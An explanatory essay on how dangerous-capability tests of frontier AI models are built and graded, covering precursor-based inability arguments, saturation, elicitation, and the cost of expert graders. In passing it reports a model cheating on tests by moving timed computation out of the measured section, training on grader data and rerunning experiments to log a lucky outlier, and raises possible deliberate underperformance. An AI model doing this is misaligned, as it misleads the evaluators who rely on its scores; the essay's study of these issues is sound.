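# Why dangerous-capability assessors default to automatically gradable tasks

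## How dangerous-capability tests are built and graded

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Assessors are mostly concerned with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it weakens an existing barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm, so an impressive skill does not count by itself.

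Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Some governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and there are independent evaluators too. The best known of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and depends on those companies for access to their models.

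The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* on testing before release that developers usually look for the upper limit of a model's ability after training it to follow instructions and before adding safeguards such as filters. They use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs, then test again with those safeguards in place to decide whether and how to release it.

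An example protocol that METR wrote in 2024 ties a model's score to four decisions: whether a company may hold the model at all (someone could steal it), use it internally, deploy it, or build a stronger successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a recent release decision. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic released the version with strict biological safeguards to the public and limited the version with looser ones to vetted users.

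### Building the test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at the testing firm Pattern Labs, advise in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that test designers work backwards from the decision the test will inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow a model's deployment, and worries that software developers at, say, a power company could use the model to attack the company from inside. These developers can already program and know the site, but they lack the skill of moving from one machine to the next across a network, so that is the capability to test. The threshold might be moving across the network undetected by standard security software. Gekker and colleagues also want a threshold that is convenient to measure and that experts can agree a model has or has not crossed. These requirements are sensible, and they favour tasks that a program can score.

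A model's first attempt is seldom its best, so assessors try to draw out its best performance with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. METR's 2024 protocol gives a practical standard for when to stop, which is when another team could not quickly and predictably get a better result. Assessors usually tune the prompts on one set of tasks and take the final score on another, because a prompt that contained the answers would produce a perfect score without showing what the model can do.

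To interpret the score, assessors then need a human baseline, which is the result or time that people achieve on the same task. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience on average work through most of the tasks, and their times become the measure of difficulty. The baseline depends on who takes part. Drawing on their work at the UK institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that experts with ample time and web access approximate the upper bound of human ability, while novices in a hurry resemble an ordinary user without AI. Pay also affects the baseline. When the institute offered a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some participants gave short, wrong answers to hard questions and moved on.

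### Ways of grading, from least human labour to most

A harmless laboratory problem shows how grading methods differ. To find out how much protein is in a carton of milk, a student adds a dye that turns blue in the presence of protein, measures how blue the mixture is, and compares the result with solutions of known protein concentration. All her milk samples give the same high reading. She probably hasn't diluted the milk enough, so it contains far more protein than the method can measure.

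When a test has an answer key, a specialist does all the work in advance by writing a question and a list of options. A program then compares the model's chosen letter with the key. If the question asks why the readings are all high, a model that picks "too little dilution" gets the point. The assessor learns that the model can recognise the diagnosis, but not whether it would have thought of it without seeing the options. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer open questions partly because models can reach the right letter by ruling out the wrong ones.

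With a test suite, people also do their work beforehand, but the model has to produce something that works. The student's problem could become a programming task in which the model writes a program that reads a file of readings and returns the protein content. The assessor's software runs the program on files whose true values are known and counts the matches. Sometimes the software measures a quantity instead, such as how fast the program runs. Guessing helps little, but the tests cover only what their writer thought to include. A program could return the right number for every clean file and still accept the student's useless readings without a warning.

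Answers to open questions have to be read to be graded, so the specialist writes a rubric (written criteria for awarding points), and a second AI model, the autograder, scores each answer against it. The UK institute uses this method for answers of 100 to 400 words, and its experts typically grade 50 answers from a new model to check the autograder. In the milk example, the rubric might give full marks for naming the excess protein and proposing a series of dilutions, and half marks for the diagnosis alone. Under the institute's sample instructions, the autograder may not credit anything outside the rubric, so a sound idea that the specialist did not think of gets no points. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science questions, lists two further limits: a rubric is less objective than a check on a single number, and written questions do not test laboratory work.

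When experts judge the answers, the work comes after the model has finished and must be repeated for every answer. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, experts in each occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had made them, and each comparison took more than an hour. Experts also do red-teaming, in which they pose as someone who means harm, question the model over many turns, and follow up on answers that look weak or worrying. A biochemist reading the model's advice to the student might notice that it calls for volumes too small for a classroom pipette, even if no rubric mentioned pipettes. But the biochemist is still judging only text, and cannot tell from it what the student would do in the lab.

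An uplift study compares what people achieve with an AI model and without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. In the milk example, forty students might do the procedure, half with the model and half with only web search, and the assessor would compare their figures with the true protein content. Somebody would have to recruit and supervise the students and supply the laboratory. The result would show whether the model's advice works for beginners, but not what a trained chemist could do with it. With only forty students, random variation could easily hide a modest benefit.

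An uplift study is a way of arranging a comparison, and a person or a machine must still grade what the participants produce. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study with machine-gradable results, participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to a newer or an older Claude model, instead of including the usual group with no AI. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study was expensive because it needed human participants, since scoring their work only required timing a program.

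### Grading and scope are separate choices

How a task is graded is separate from how much of the dangerous work it covers. An end-to-end task covers all the work leading to the outcome of concern. A precursor task is a smaller or easier task, thought to be necessary for the dangerous one and tested in its place. An automatically graded task does not have to be small, and a realistic task does not have to be graded by an expert, though quizzes can give that impression because they are both small and automatically graded.

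A complex task can still be easy to grade automatically, and security exercises are the standard example. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the "flag" is a hidden piece of text that the contestant can reach only by solving the challenge, for instance by breaking into a practice system. The break-in may take many steps and much ingenuity, but the grading program only compares the submitted text with the flag. Ordinary software tasks can be similar. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. A program could check whether the app is in the store, but Kapoor and colleagues still recommend reading a few such runs closely, because the outcome alone doesn't show how the agent got there.

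Even small tasks can need an expert to grade them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines a popular benchmark of repairs to real software. The human-written repairs in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. Four people who maintain the software reviewed 296 repairs written by AI models. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers approved only 68% of the human repairs they were shown, all of which their projects had already accepted. They rejected some repairs for style and others because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else.

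Other tasks can't be graded by a program. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included one in METR's latest round of tests, which asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models came out borderline above METR's threshold.

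In biology, studies of the same type can give different answers if they differ in scope. In a separate brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes knowledge needed for one step of making a biological threat from the ability to carry steps out. CSIS reports results on both sides of a similar distinction. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The studies may have differed in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but an assessor who had run just the writing study would have found the results much more alarming.

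### Inability arguments and gradability bias

Many assessments are meant to support an inability argument, which is the argument that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Anthropic's finding that its model could not replace rare weapons experts is one example. METR's 2024 protocol included a numerical version, in which a model that could complete only tasks that take humans less than about an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Models have since far exceeded that limit, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

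Gradability bias is the error that results when assessors draw conclusions about capability from tasks chosen for being easy to score. It can make a model seem more or less capable than it is. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real programming tasks, but when METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, they found none usable as it stood. The automatic score therefore overstated the model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate ability, since they favour short tasks and small computing budgets. Understating ability is the more dangerous error in an inability argument because it can lead to the release of a harmful model, while overstating ability leads to needless caution.

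The Frontier Model Forum's biology brief lists 18 public assessments from 2023 and 2024. Twelve used benchmarks, which the Forum describes as typically automated, while six used red-teaming and six used controlled trials, with some using more than one method. The list is incomplete, but it shows a clear, though far from universal, preference for automatic scoring. The most consequential recent judgements rely more on tests run by people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, found that Anthropic's case on novel weapons rested mostly on such tests. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* attributes the shift to saturation, meaning that models score so high on the formal tests that the tests no longer set a limit on their ability, and complains that the replacements are largely "vibe checks".

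Assessors can use expert judgement, and at the top thresholds they increasingly have to. Why do they otherwise choose tasks a program can score, and what would change that? The possible reasons are practical: experts are expensive, the time before a release is short, companies and governments want repeatable, comparable results, and experts sometimes disagree about the same work.

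## When an easily graded task can support a claim of inability

Assessors rarely set a model the dangerous task itself, which could be illegal, take months, or do real harm if the model succeeded. They set it a precursor task and reason from the result:

1. Whoever can do the dangerous task can also do the precursor.
2. The model fails the precursor, even after thorough elicitation.
3. So the model cannot do the dangerous task.

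The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the argument doesn't require an expert grader. A quiz or a timed programming task is enough, as long as the model fails it. This is probably the best reason for testing dangerous capabilities with easily graded tasks, and developers have relied on it. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic explains that it used to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research by showing that models failed a suite of automated tasks. Those models lacked abilities that such research probably requires, so the conclusion was also only probable.

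### Ways around the precursor

Suppose the student with the carton of milk can't work out a series of dilutions. She could still find out how much protein the milk contains by using a method with a wider range, sending a sample to a commercial laboratory, or reading the label on the carton.

AI models have similar ways around a missing skill. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's biology tests, Cai (2025) reports that general AI models are making it easier to use specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that was poor at predicting protein shapes by itself would fail a test of that skill but could still get the answer from AlphaFold. A precursor therefore supports the argument better if the model has tools during the test, or if the skill is hard to get from elsewhere.

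Sometimes a precursor task is necessary only for an outcome more ambitious than the harmful one, so failing it doesn't rule out harm. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that AI could speed up research dangerously without meeting that standard. Progress could still accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other fields, inferring that a model unable to automate AI research would be safe in those fields too. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument, such as one based on comparing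 models with human experts in several fields.

Test designers face a trade-off when choosing a precursor skill to test. The more basic the skill, the safer it is to call it necessary, since hardly anyone who can design a new virus would fail a school biology exam. But models soon pass basic tests. Models will take longer to pass a test of a harder skill, but it is easier to imagine a dangerous model that lacks that particular skill.

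### Failures that better elicitation would remove

In one of Anthropic's automated tasks, a model has to make a kernel, a piece of low-level code, run faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. With the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold, just short of the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark. On the standard scaffold it also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, whose best result was 252-fold.

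Refusals can also look like inability. Cai's finding that AI agents matched the median human expert at writing scripts and protocols for biological tasks covers only models that didn't refuse. Developers try to avoid refusals by testing versions without safeguards, and for Opus 4.6 Anthropic also counted the best score from any version saved during training. But a version without safeguards may differ in other ways. Anthropic suspected that the version of Mythos 5.1 it gave to its biology red-teamers had somewhat more severe weaknesses than the finished model, which modestly lowered its confidence in the assessment. In the system card, Anthropic describes drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness as difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of AI. A model might also hold back deliberately, although Anthropic found no instance of this when monitoring Mythos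 5.1.

A bare score of zero is weak evidence of inability. It becomes stronger if the assessor can say how many attempts the model had, which tools it used, and whether anybody tried a second scaffold.

### What a pass means

If a model passes the precursor task, assessors lose the reason for believing that it can't do the dangerous task. The pass doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous task, which requires other abilities as well.

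Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model can do the dangerous task. If it can, it will pass the precursor task 95% of the time, and if it can't, it will pass 40% of the time. The 5% failure rate for a capable model allows for poor elicitation and for ways to do the dangerous task without the precursor. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the chance that the model can do the dangerous task from 20% to about 2%. A pass raises it to about 37%, which is a reason to run more expensive tests.

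Now suppose that models in general improve, and even those that cannot do the dangerous task pass the precursor 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 20%, so the assessors have learned nothing from the pass. An easily graded precursor is a sound first filter only while models fail it.

Biology offers a real example of a passed test that proves little. Cai reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median expert virologist on written questions about laboratory problems. Yet in the laboratory trial with 153 participants, later models made no significant difference to whether people completed the procedure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have rapidly reached high scores on publicly described benchmarks, even on questions that specialists wrote to test practical laboratory skill. It also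 finds that the benchmarks omit so much of real work that it is hard to tell what the scores imply about weapons.

### Which way easy grading errs

Automatic grading can overstate a model's ability. In METR's 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points), but none of the 15 submissions that METR staff read was usable without changes. The 18 tasks were requests for a fix or a new feature from two large open-source software projects. Each had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model couldn't see the maintainers' tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them.

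The staff excluded submissions in which the model had found the human solution online. They judged whether the code was mergeable, meaning good enough to go into the project without substantial further work. Of the four submissions that had passed the automatic tests, one had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one of these four, about a third of the time the maintainers typically took to do a job from scratch. The average across all 15 submissions was 42 minutes.

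METR gives several reasons for caution. Both projects are mature and have stricter standards than most software. METR had to choose issues with thorough tests, and people may describe such issues more clearly than ordinary work. It spent little effort on elicitation, and a better scaffold might close part of the gap. The repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. Only four submissions passed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so the comparison is better evidence about the direction of the error than about its size today.

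An automatic score that ignores documentation and tidiness overstates a model's ability. This is the safer error in a claim of inability, since a model that fails the automatic test would also fail a review that demands both.

How generous the 38% is depends on what the harm requires, though. A program for breaking into a power company has to work, but it doesn't need documentation, clean code or a maintainer's approval. For that purpose, 38% may be closer to the truth than zero. Anyone able to do the 26 minutes of repair could also use the model's work, so a model that can't finish a job alone may still help a person finish it.

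Cheating can also inflate scores. One of Anthropic's tests timed how fast a program trained a small AI model, and Anthropic caught Mythos Preview moving the real computation outside the timed part of the program. In another test, the model found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic discarded these attempts. If it had missed them, the model would have looked more capable than it was, which is again an error on the side of caution.

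Scoring by milestones has the opposite fault. Google DeepMind used it in its 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities because a model may succeed at a long task so rarely that ordinary testing records no successes. If a task has two steps and the model completes each one time in 20, it will complete both about one time in 400, so 100 full attempts will most likely produce no successes. The assessor instead tests each step 100 times, starting the model at the second step as if it had finished the first, and multiplies the two success rates. This takes about as much computing as 100 full attempts and gives a much steadier estimate.

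The multiplication assumes that the model must pass every milestone in order. Researchers tested this on ten small tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, running each task and each step 100 times. The milestone estimates were generally accurate when an attempt counted as successful only if the model completed every step in the prescribed order. They were too low when any attempt that reached the right final answer counted, and for seven of the ten tasks the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Models had skipped steps, guessed their way past them, or taken unplanned routes, such as working in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour on a problem about speed. Because the milestone method treats every step as a precursor, each step that a model can get around makes the estimate too low.

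DeepMind's fallback for steps that the model never completed has a similar bias. An expert reads the model's suggestions for its next action, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks suggestion number *i*, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i*+1)). This halves the estimate even when the model's first suggestion is right. A task with ten trivial steps, each of which the model gets right first time, would get an estimate of about 0.1%.

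For a claim of inability, it is better to check only the outcome, because an estimate that is too low can clear a model that would succeed if allowed to work in its own way. A program that looks for the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise accepts any route to it, whereas a checklist of steps accepts only the routes its author foresaw. But checking only outcomes can leave rare successes undetected. A model that fails a hundred times in a row could still succeed about 3% of the time, and an attacker with enough computing power could try thousands of times.

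### Saturation

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest version, the information a question gives about a model's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but about 0.01 when *p* is 99%, so an assessor would need roughly 25 questions at 99% to learn as much as from one at 50%. On a saturated test, the model has about a 99% chance of answering nearly every question correctly.

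Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations of AI research, and that these evaluations no longer helped to rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled that ability out. It still failed some tests. It passed only 66% of the harder checks on a compiler it had to write, against a required 90%, and completed slightly fewer than half of 45 difficult software repairs.

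Failing one precursor task is enough to support a claim of inability if the dangerous capability requires the skill it tests. Opus 4.6 wrote a poor compiler, but Anthropic did not argue that this made it safe, presumably because plenty of good AI researchers couldn't write a better one. The suite was persuasive when models failed nearly all of it. Once they failed only a few tasks, the argument depended on whether the skills they lacked were necessary, and nobody seems to have thought they were.

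The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do so. Some of the five who had not said "unlikely" had given other answers that didn't fit well with their optimism. Anthropic contacted all five, concluded that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16.

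METR criticized this survey severely. Anthropic followed up only with the five participants who had given alarming answers, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. METR therefore thinks it more accurate to report that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each believed there was a 40% chance would all have chosen it, and their agreement would not show that the risk was low. The survey's text included its purpose, which was to help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading about capabilities that the company did not expect to see soon. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of the model automating a field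 of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the survey and the other evidence in Anthropic's original report.

The survey found weaknesses that the automated tests had missed. Staff said that Opus 4.6 lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans, and couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task. These weaknesses matter a great deal in research but hardly show in a task with a clear goal and a score.

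For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic asked no follow-up questions this time, although it suspected that they would have lowered the numbers. It found the model below the threshold mainly because of the experience of using it every day, on which its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of such decisions, based a qualitative judgement. Anthropic admits in the system card that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, because the model does so well on anything precise enough to be a formal test. In one of the card's examples, Mythos Preview sped up a program, then ran about 160 further experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. A grading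 program that kept the fastest time would have rewarded this, but a person reading the log could see that the extra experiments had achieved nothing.

By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running the old tasks. For Mythos 5.1 it again relied mostly on daily use, along with an index that combines many benchmarks to track the trend across models, and internal measures of whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. It kept many of those measures private. METR also tested the model for ten working days and found it impressive at a task with a clear numerical goal, but below expert level at the two tasks that needed the most judgement.

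Anthropic now makes the precursor argument with a harder test, CoBench. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. An AI model grades the answer against the known cause. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and it treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't replace them. CoBench is a better precursor than a compiler because its problems come from the job itself. It is still an imperfect measure of usefulness. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

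Other fields have the same problem. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress. By late 2025, Cai was calling many biology tests "pretty much saturated". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a broad study of saturation, suggests that a different style of question won't help much. It found that saturation depended most consistently on a benchmark's age and number of questions, and that task format had no strong effect.

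Some biology tests are still useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), applied item response theory to benchmarks of biological knowledge and skill that could serve either medicine or weapons. It found that many tasks no longer gave any information, but a set of difficult ones still separated stronger models from weaker ones. An assessor could therefore drop much of the old material and concentrate on what remains. The study also found, less reassuringly, that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that are, at least in theory, relevant to real risks. A task can also separate two models without being something a weapon-maker has to do, so these tasks are better at showing which model is stronger than at showing that either is safe.

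Assessors may be able to learn more from a saturated test by looking at how models solve it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges saw only correct solutions to easy questions, compared newer models' solutions with older models', and predicted how well the newer models would do on harder questions. Their error was about a fifth of that from simply guessing that each new model would match the average of its predecessors. That guess should be easy to beat, but the judges failed to beat it in four of the ten half-year periods tested in mathematics and science. They also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, when these appeared in early 2025. A method that underrates a new kind of model is least reliable when an assessor most needs a warning. The method also worked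 much less well in coding, cybersecurity and science when the judges couldn't see the models' reasoning, which companies often keep private.

The usual remedy is to write harder tasks. Each new set can support a claim of inability until models pass it, but skilled people need a lot of time to write and check each one.

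## What expert judges cost and why they are scarce

Assessors pay for nearly all the human work in an automatically graded test once, when they build it, but they pay for expert judging again for every model they test.

The total cost of an expert-judged test is roughly

*F* + *M* × *n* × *r* × *g* × *t* × *w*

where *F* is the cost of building the test, *M* the number of models, *n* the number of tasks, *r* the number of runs (attempts) at each task, *g* the number of experts who grade each run, *t* the hours each of them spends on it, and *w* their hourly wage. When a program does the grading, *t* is close to zero and *F* is nearly the whole cost. The formula leaves out computing, which both kinds of test need.

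Suppose a test has 40 tasks, a model attempts each one five times, and three experts each spend two hours grading every attempt at $150 an hour. Grading one model then takes 1,200 hours of expert time and costs $180,000, and grading ten models costs $1.8 million. The hourly wage is plausible. METR assumed the same rate when it compared the cost of AI agents with that of human researchers, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used $119 an hour in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments in AI research.

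Jaffe and Sherburn's automatically scored tasks each took about 30 hours to design and build. Forty such tasks would take 1,200 hours, as much expert time as the imaginary test uses on a single model. Automatic scoring would therefore save expert time overall by the second model, even if the expert-judged tasks had taken no time to write.

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked AI agents to reproduce the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. For their cost comparison, they assumed only 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt, against $66 for an AI judge. They ran six models three times on every paper, so using one human grader per attempt would have taken 4,320 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and cost $432,000. They concluded that the test was impractical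 without automated grading. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND likewise said they built an autograder because expert judging was expensive and slow.

The gap looks smaller once computing is included. Starace and colleagues put the computing cost of one 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 model at about $400. With grading included, an attempt costs $466 with the AI judge and $1,600 with a human expert, about three and a half times as much. Computing may also take a growing share of the total as models work on longer tasks. The Decoder reports that METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 on one programming problem. At the $900 per attempt in the illustration above, expert reading would add only 9% to the cost of a run that used the full $10,000. Longer runs leave more to read, though, so *t* could grow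 too.

### Experts behind the automatic tests

Automatic scoring doesn't remove the need for experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a set of questions about solving problems in the laboratory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, each of which has four to ten statements to judge. A program scores the answers, so the virologists' work belongs to *F*.

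Human baselines can cost far more than building the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, whose attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total, mostly in salary. Building the eight tasks took around 240 hours, worth less than $30,000 at the same wage. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, cost $282.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on 2,529 hours of human baselines, although a program scored every task in its main suite. METR recorded the contractors' screens and voices, reviewed the recordings to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. It used only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes. On one large set of tasks, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts after applying this and other checks. People's failure rate on the longer tasks was often above 50%.

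In 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, estimated that two baseline attempts at each of 50 new tasks, which would each take a person 32 hours, would cost more than a million dollars. That is 3,200 hours of work at more than $300 an hour, about twice the wage METR assumed for research labour. Failed attempts could explain the difference. If half of all attempts fail, two successes per task require about 6,400 hours, or $960,000 at $150 an hour.

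METR has mostly gone without such baselines. When it enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but only five of these had measured human times, down from six. METR estimated the rest, which in the 2025 paper meant looking at informal trial runs and similar tasks. Human baselines are therefore weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for judging the strongest models.

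The expense also affects which tasks assessors choose. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, very few of METR's tasks can be ruined by a single mistake, partly because human baselines for such tasks cost more. More people fail them, so METR has to pay for more attempts. Dangerous work can leave much less room for error. An intruder who sets off one alarm may lose access to the whole network, so a score from tasks that allow mistakes may overstate what a model could do.

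Some expert baselines are cheap. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks that also require programming. For the human baseline, they hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least two years of Python and at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology. Each received $200 per finished task, with a limit of five hours. The biologists worked 175 hours in total and earned about $40 an hour, or around $7,000 altogether. By comparison, METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Low pay may not get an expert's best effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to disclose how much time and which resources their human participants had, because a poorly run baseline can understate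 human performance and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Assessors can spread the cost of building a test and collecting baselines over every model they test, but only until the test saturates. METR released its larger suite at the end of January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the suite as nearly saturated. A million dollars of baselines costs $100,000 per model if the tasks last for ten models and $250,000 if they last for four, which is more than the $180,000 that expert judging costs in the illustration. An expert-judged test may need baselines too, but a specialist can often tell whether a piece of work is good enough without timing other people on the same task. If models keep improving this quickly, automatic scoring could lose much of its price advantage.

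### Where assessors can save

The terms after *F* are multiplied together, so modest cuts to several of them greatly reduce the cost. With 20 tasks instead of 40, two runs instead of five and one grader instead of three, the imaginary test takes 80 hours and costs $12,000 per model. Each cut makes the result less reliable in a different way.

With fewer tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones remain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people about 14 and a half hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20. A program scored those tasks, but a small set of expert-graded tasks would have the same problem.

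Fewer runs make it easier to miss a rare success. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only a 20% chance in one. Cutting runs is therefore a bad way to save money when the result has to support an argument that the model can't do the task. Using one grader instead of three cuts grading costs by two-thirds, and how much reliability is lost depends on how often experts disagree.

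Starace and colleagues made grading easier by dividing the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, each of which an expert who knew the paper could check in under 15 minutes. Most of the effort then shifted to writing the rubrics. Each one took many tens of hours, and the team found it hard to train other people to write them well.

Assessors can also have people read only some of the attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every run, and people checked only the submissions it flagged. This works if the auditor rarely misses cheating. An assessor can also reduce *M* by sending a model to the experts only if it passes an automatic precursor test, though this saves less as more models pass.

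Hiring less specialised people at a lower wage can cost more overall. METR gave several real jobs from one of its own software projects to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the project. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One repair that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. A maintainer paid three times the contractor's wage would still have been cheaper. The contractors were doing the work rather than grading it, but a grader who doesn't know the project has to learn the same things before she can tell whether a repair is right.

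METR had the maintainers grade three models' work on these six small jobs by hand, on a scale from fundamentally wrong to acceptable without changes. The main suite at the time had 170 tasks. Hand-graded tests tend to be small, which makes their results easy to dismiss as anecdotes.

Evaluators save the most on expert judges by designing tasks that need no judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to have a clear numerical score that a program can usually compute in under ten minutes. On four of the tasks, they also tried hiding the scoring method and the practice data from the model. They measure skill by how little computing a model needs to match an expert's result, and on this measure Claude Opus 5.0 fell to 49% of its normal level and Opus 4.5 to 40%. Neither drop is statistically significant, because four tasks are too few. But a clear target may well make research easier,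 and if so, these tasks overstate models' skill at research that lacks one.

### Too few qualified people

Expert hours aren't interchangeable, though the formula treats them as if they were. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, matched each human participant to questions in that person's subfield. It also needed two separate groups of specialists, one to help build the benchmark and one to answer its questions, because people who already know the answers can't provide a fair baseline.

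One person could work the 1,200 hours in the illustration in well under a year. But if the 40 tasks covered ten subfields, and each subfield needed three graders who knew it well, the assessor might have to find 30 people and give each of them 40 hours of work. That is too much to ask as a favour but not enough to justify a job.

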